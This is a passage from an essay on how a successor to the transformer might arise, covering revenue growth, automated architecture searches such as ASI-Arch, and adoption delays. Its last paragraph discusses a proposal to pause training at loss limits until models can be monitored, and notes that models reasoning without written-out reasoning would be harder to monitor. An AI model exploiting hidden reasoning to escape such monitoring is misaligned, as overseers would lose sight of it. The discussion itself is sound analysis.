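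Revenue growth could also explain part of the change, because it lets companies buy more computation. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

Even if GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, as rumoured, looping in that model can't have started the faster decline, because Astra came out in September, seven months after the bend. It might have helped to continue the decline. There is also some doubt about the curve itself. Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects a measurement artifact, that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the test sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that Ord is right. A change of tokens in 2024 could not by itself explain a bend in 2026.

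If gw is right, useful ideas went unused for up to two years inside a rich laboratory because the large training run that would have used them kept failing to happen. The episode would then be evidence for a longer adoption lag.

### Machines that design networks

AI systems have searched for architectures since before the transformer. In November 2016, two Google researchers described a program that designed recurrent cells by trial and error. Its best cell lowered the record perplexity on a standard collection of text from 66.0 to 62.4. Seven months later, the transformer made recurrent cells much less important. The program could not have found the transformer, because its designers had limited the search to recurrent networks.

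In a later search, in January 2019, Google researchers started from the transformer and used simulated evolution to produce the Evolved Transformer, which matched the original's translation quality with over a third fewer parameters. Google built its chatbot Meena on it a year later, but GPT-3 and PaLM stayed much closer to the standard transformer.

Language models have since been used to propose ideas as well. In July 2025 a team in China described ASI-Arch, a system whose agents proposed, programmed and tested new forms of linear attention. It ran 1,773 experiments in 20,000 GPU hours, or about 11 GPU hours each, and found 106 designs that did better than human-made ones in small models. No leading model is known to use any of them.

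Whether such searches will produce a successor depends partly on how well small tests predict large ones. METR (July 2026) cautioned that agents may find good solutions to toy problems without being able to improve the highly optimized algorithms at the frontier. Pachocki similarly doesn't yet trust AI to design complex systems, though it now finishes in a weekend experiments that once took him a week of coding (The Decoder, *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*).

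Some designs may also help only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that if AI speeds up research while the supply of chips stays about the same, past gains would overstate future ones, because some methods became valuable only as laboratories bought more computation. In his invented example, a year's new algorithms look about 3.3 times as efficient when the company also triples its computation, and 2.5 times as efficient when it doesn't. He concludes that the correction for this effect is probably small.

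A small test would have revealed the transformer's advantage. On the curves fitted by Gundlach and colleagues, its advantage over LSTMs was already about sevenfold at $10^{16}$ operations, which is tiny by today's standards. A successor whose advantage also shows at small scale should stand out in automated searches, if they are allowed to look beyond variations on attention. One whose advantage appears only in the largest runs would have to wait for a laboratory willing to risk such a run on it.

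Automated research may help the transformer first. Patel and Han report Greenblatt's observation that an automated researcher can simply try out improvements to training data and measure the results. If agents find better data faster than they find better architectures, transformers will improve while the search for a replacement continues.

### The old delays and the new ones

Most of the 35 months between "Attention Is All You Need" and GPT-3 came from delays that no longer apply. Researchers already know about generative pretraining, and nobody has to persuade a laboratory that larger scale improves models. A training run the size of GPT-3's is now a modest experiment, and companies no longer hesitate to sell chatbots.

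Someone still has to find the training details that make a new design work. The final run takes three or four months, and smaller tests and later training take at least a few more, so a new architecture would need at least half a year to reach a leading model even if work began on the day of publication. Moonshot came close to that minimum, taking nine months from Kimi Linear to Kimi K3. An architecture with no attention would probably take longer, since developers couldn't introduce it a few layers at a time.

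The new delays come from competition and safety. A new architecture now has to outperform transformers that have been refined for nine years, and a laboratory that succeeds may keep its method secret, which would delay adoption elsewhere. Pachocki has proposed that developers agree on limits to pretraining loss and stop at each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Under such an agreement, an architecture that sharply lowered the loss would reach the next limit sooner, and one that let models reason without writing their reasoning out would make the required monitoring harder. Kaplan is keen to work on shared measures but points out drawbacks to using loss as a limit. Laboratories could put more effort into reinforcement learning or use the pause to look for better ways to train, and the search for a successor to the transformer could continue in the meantime.
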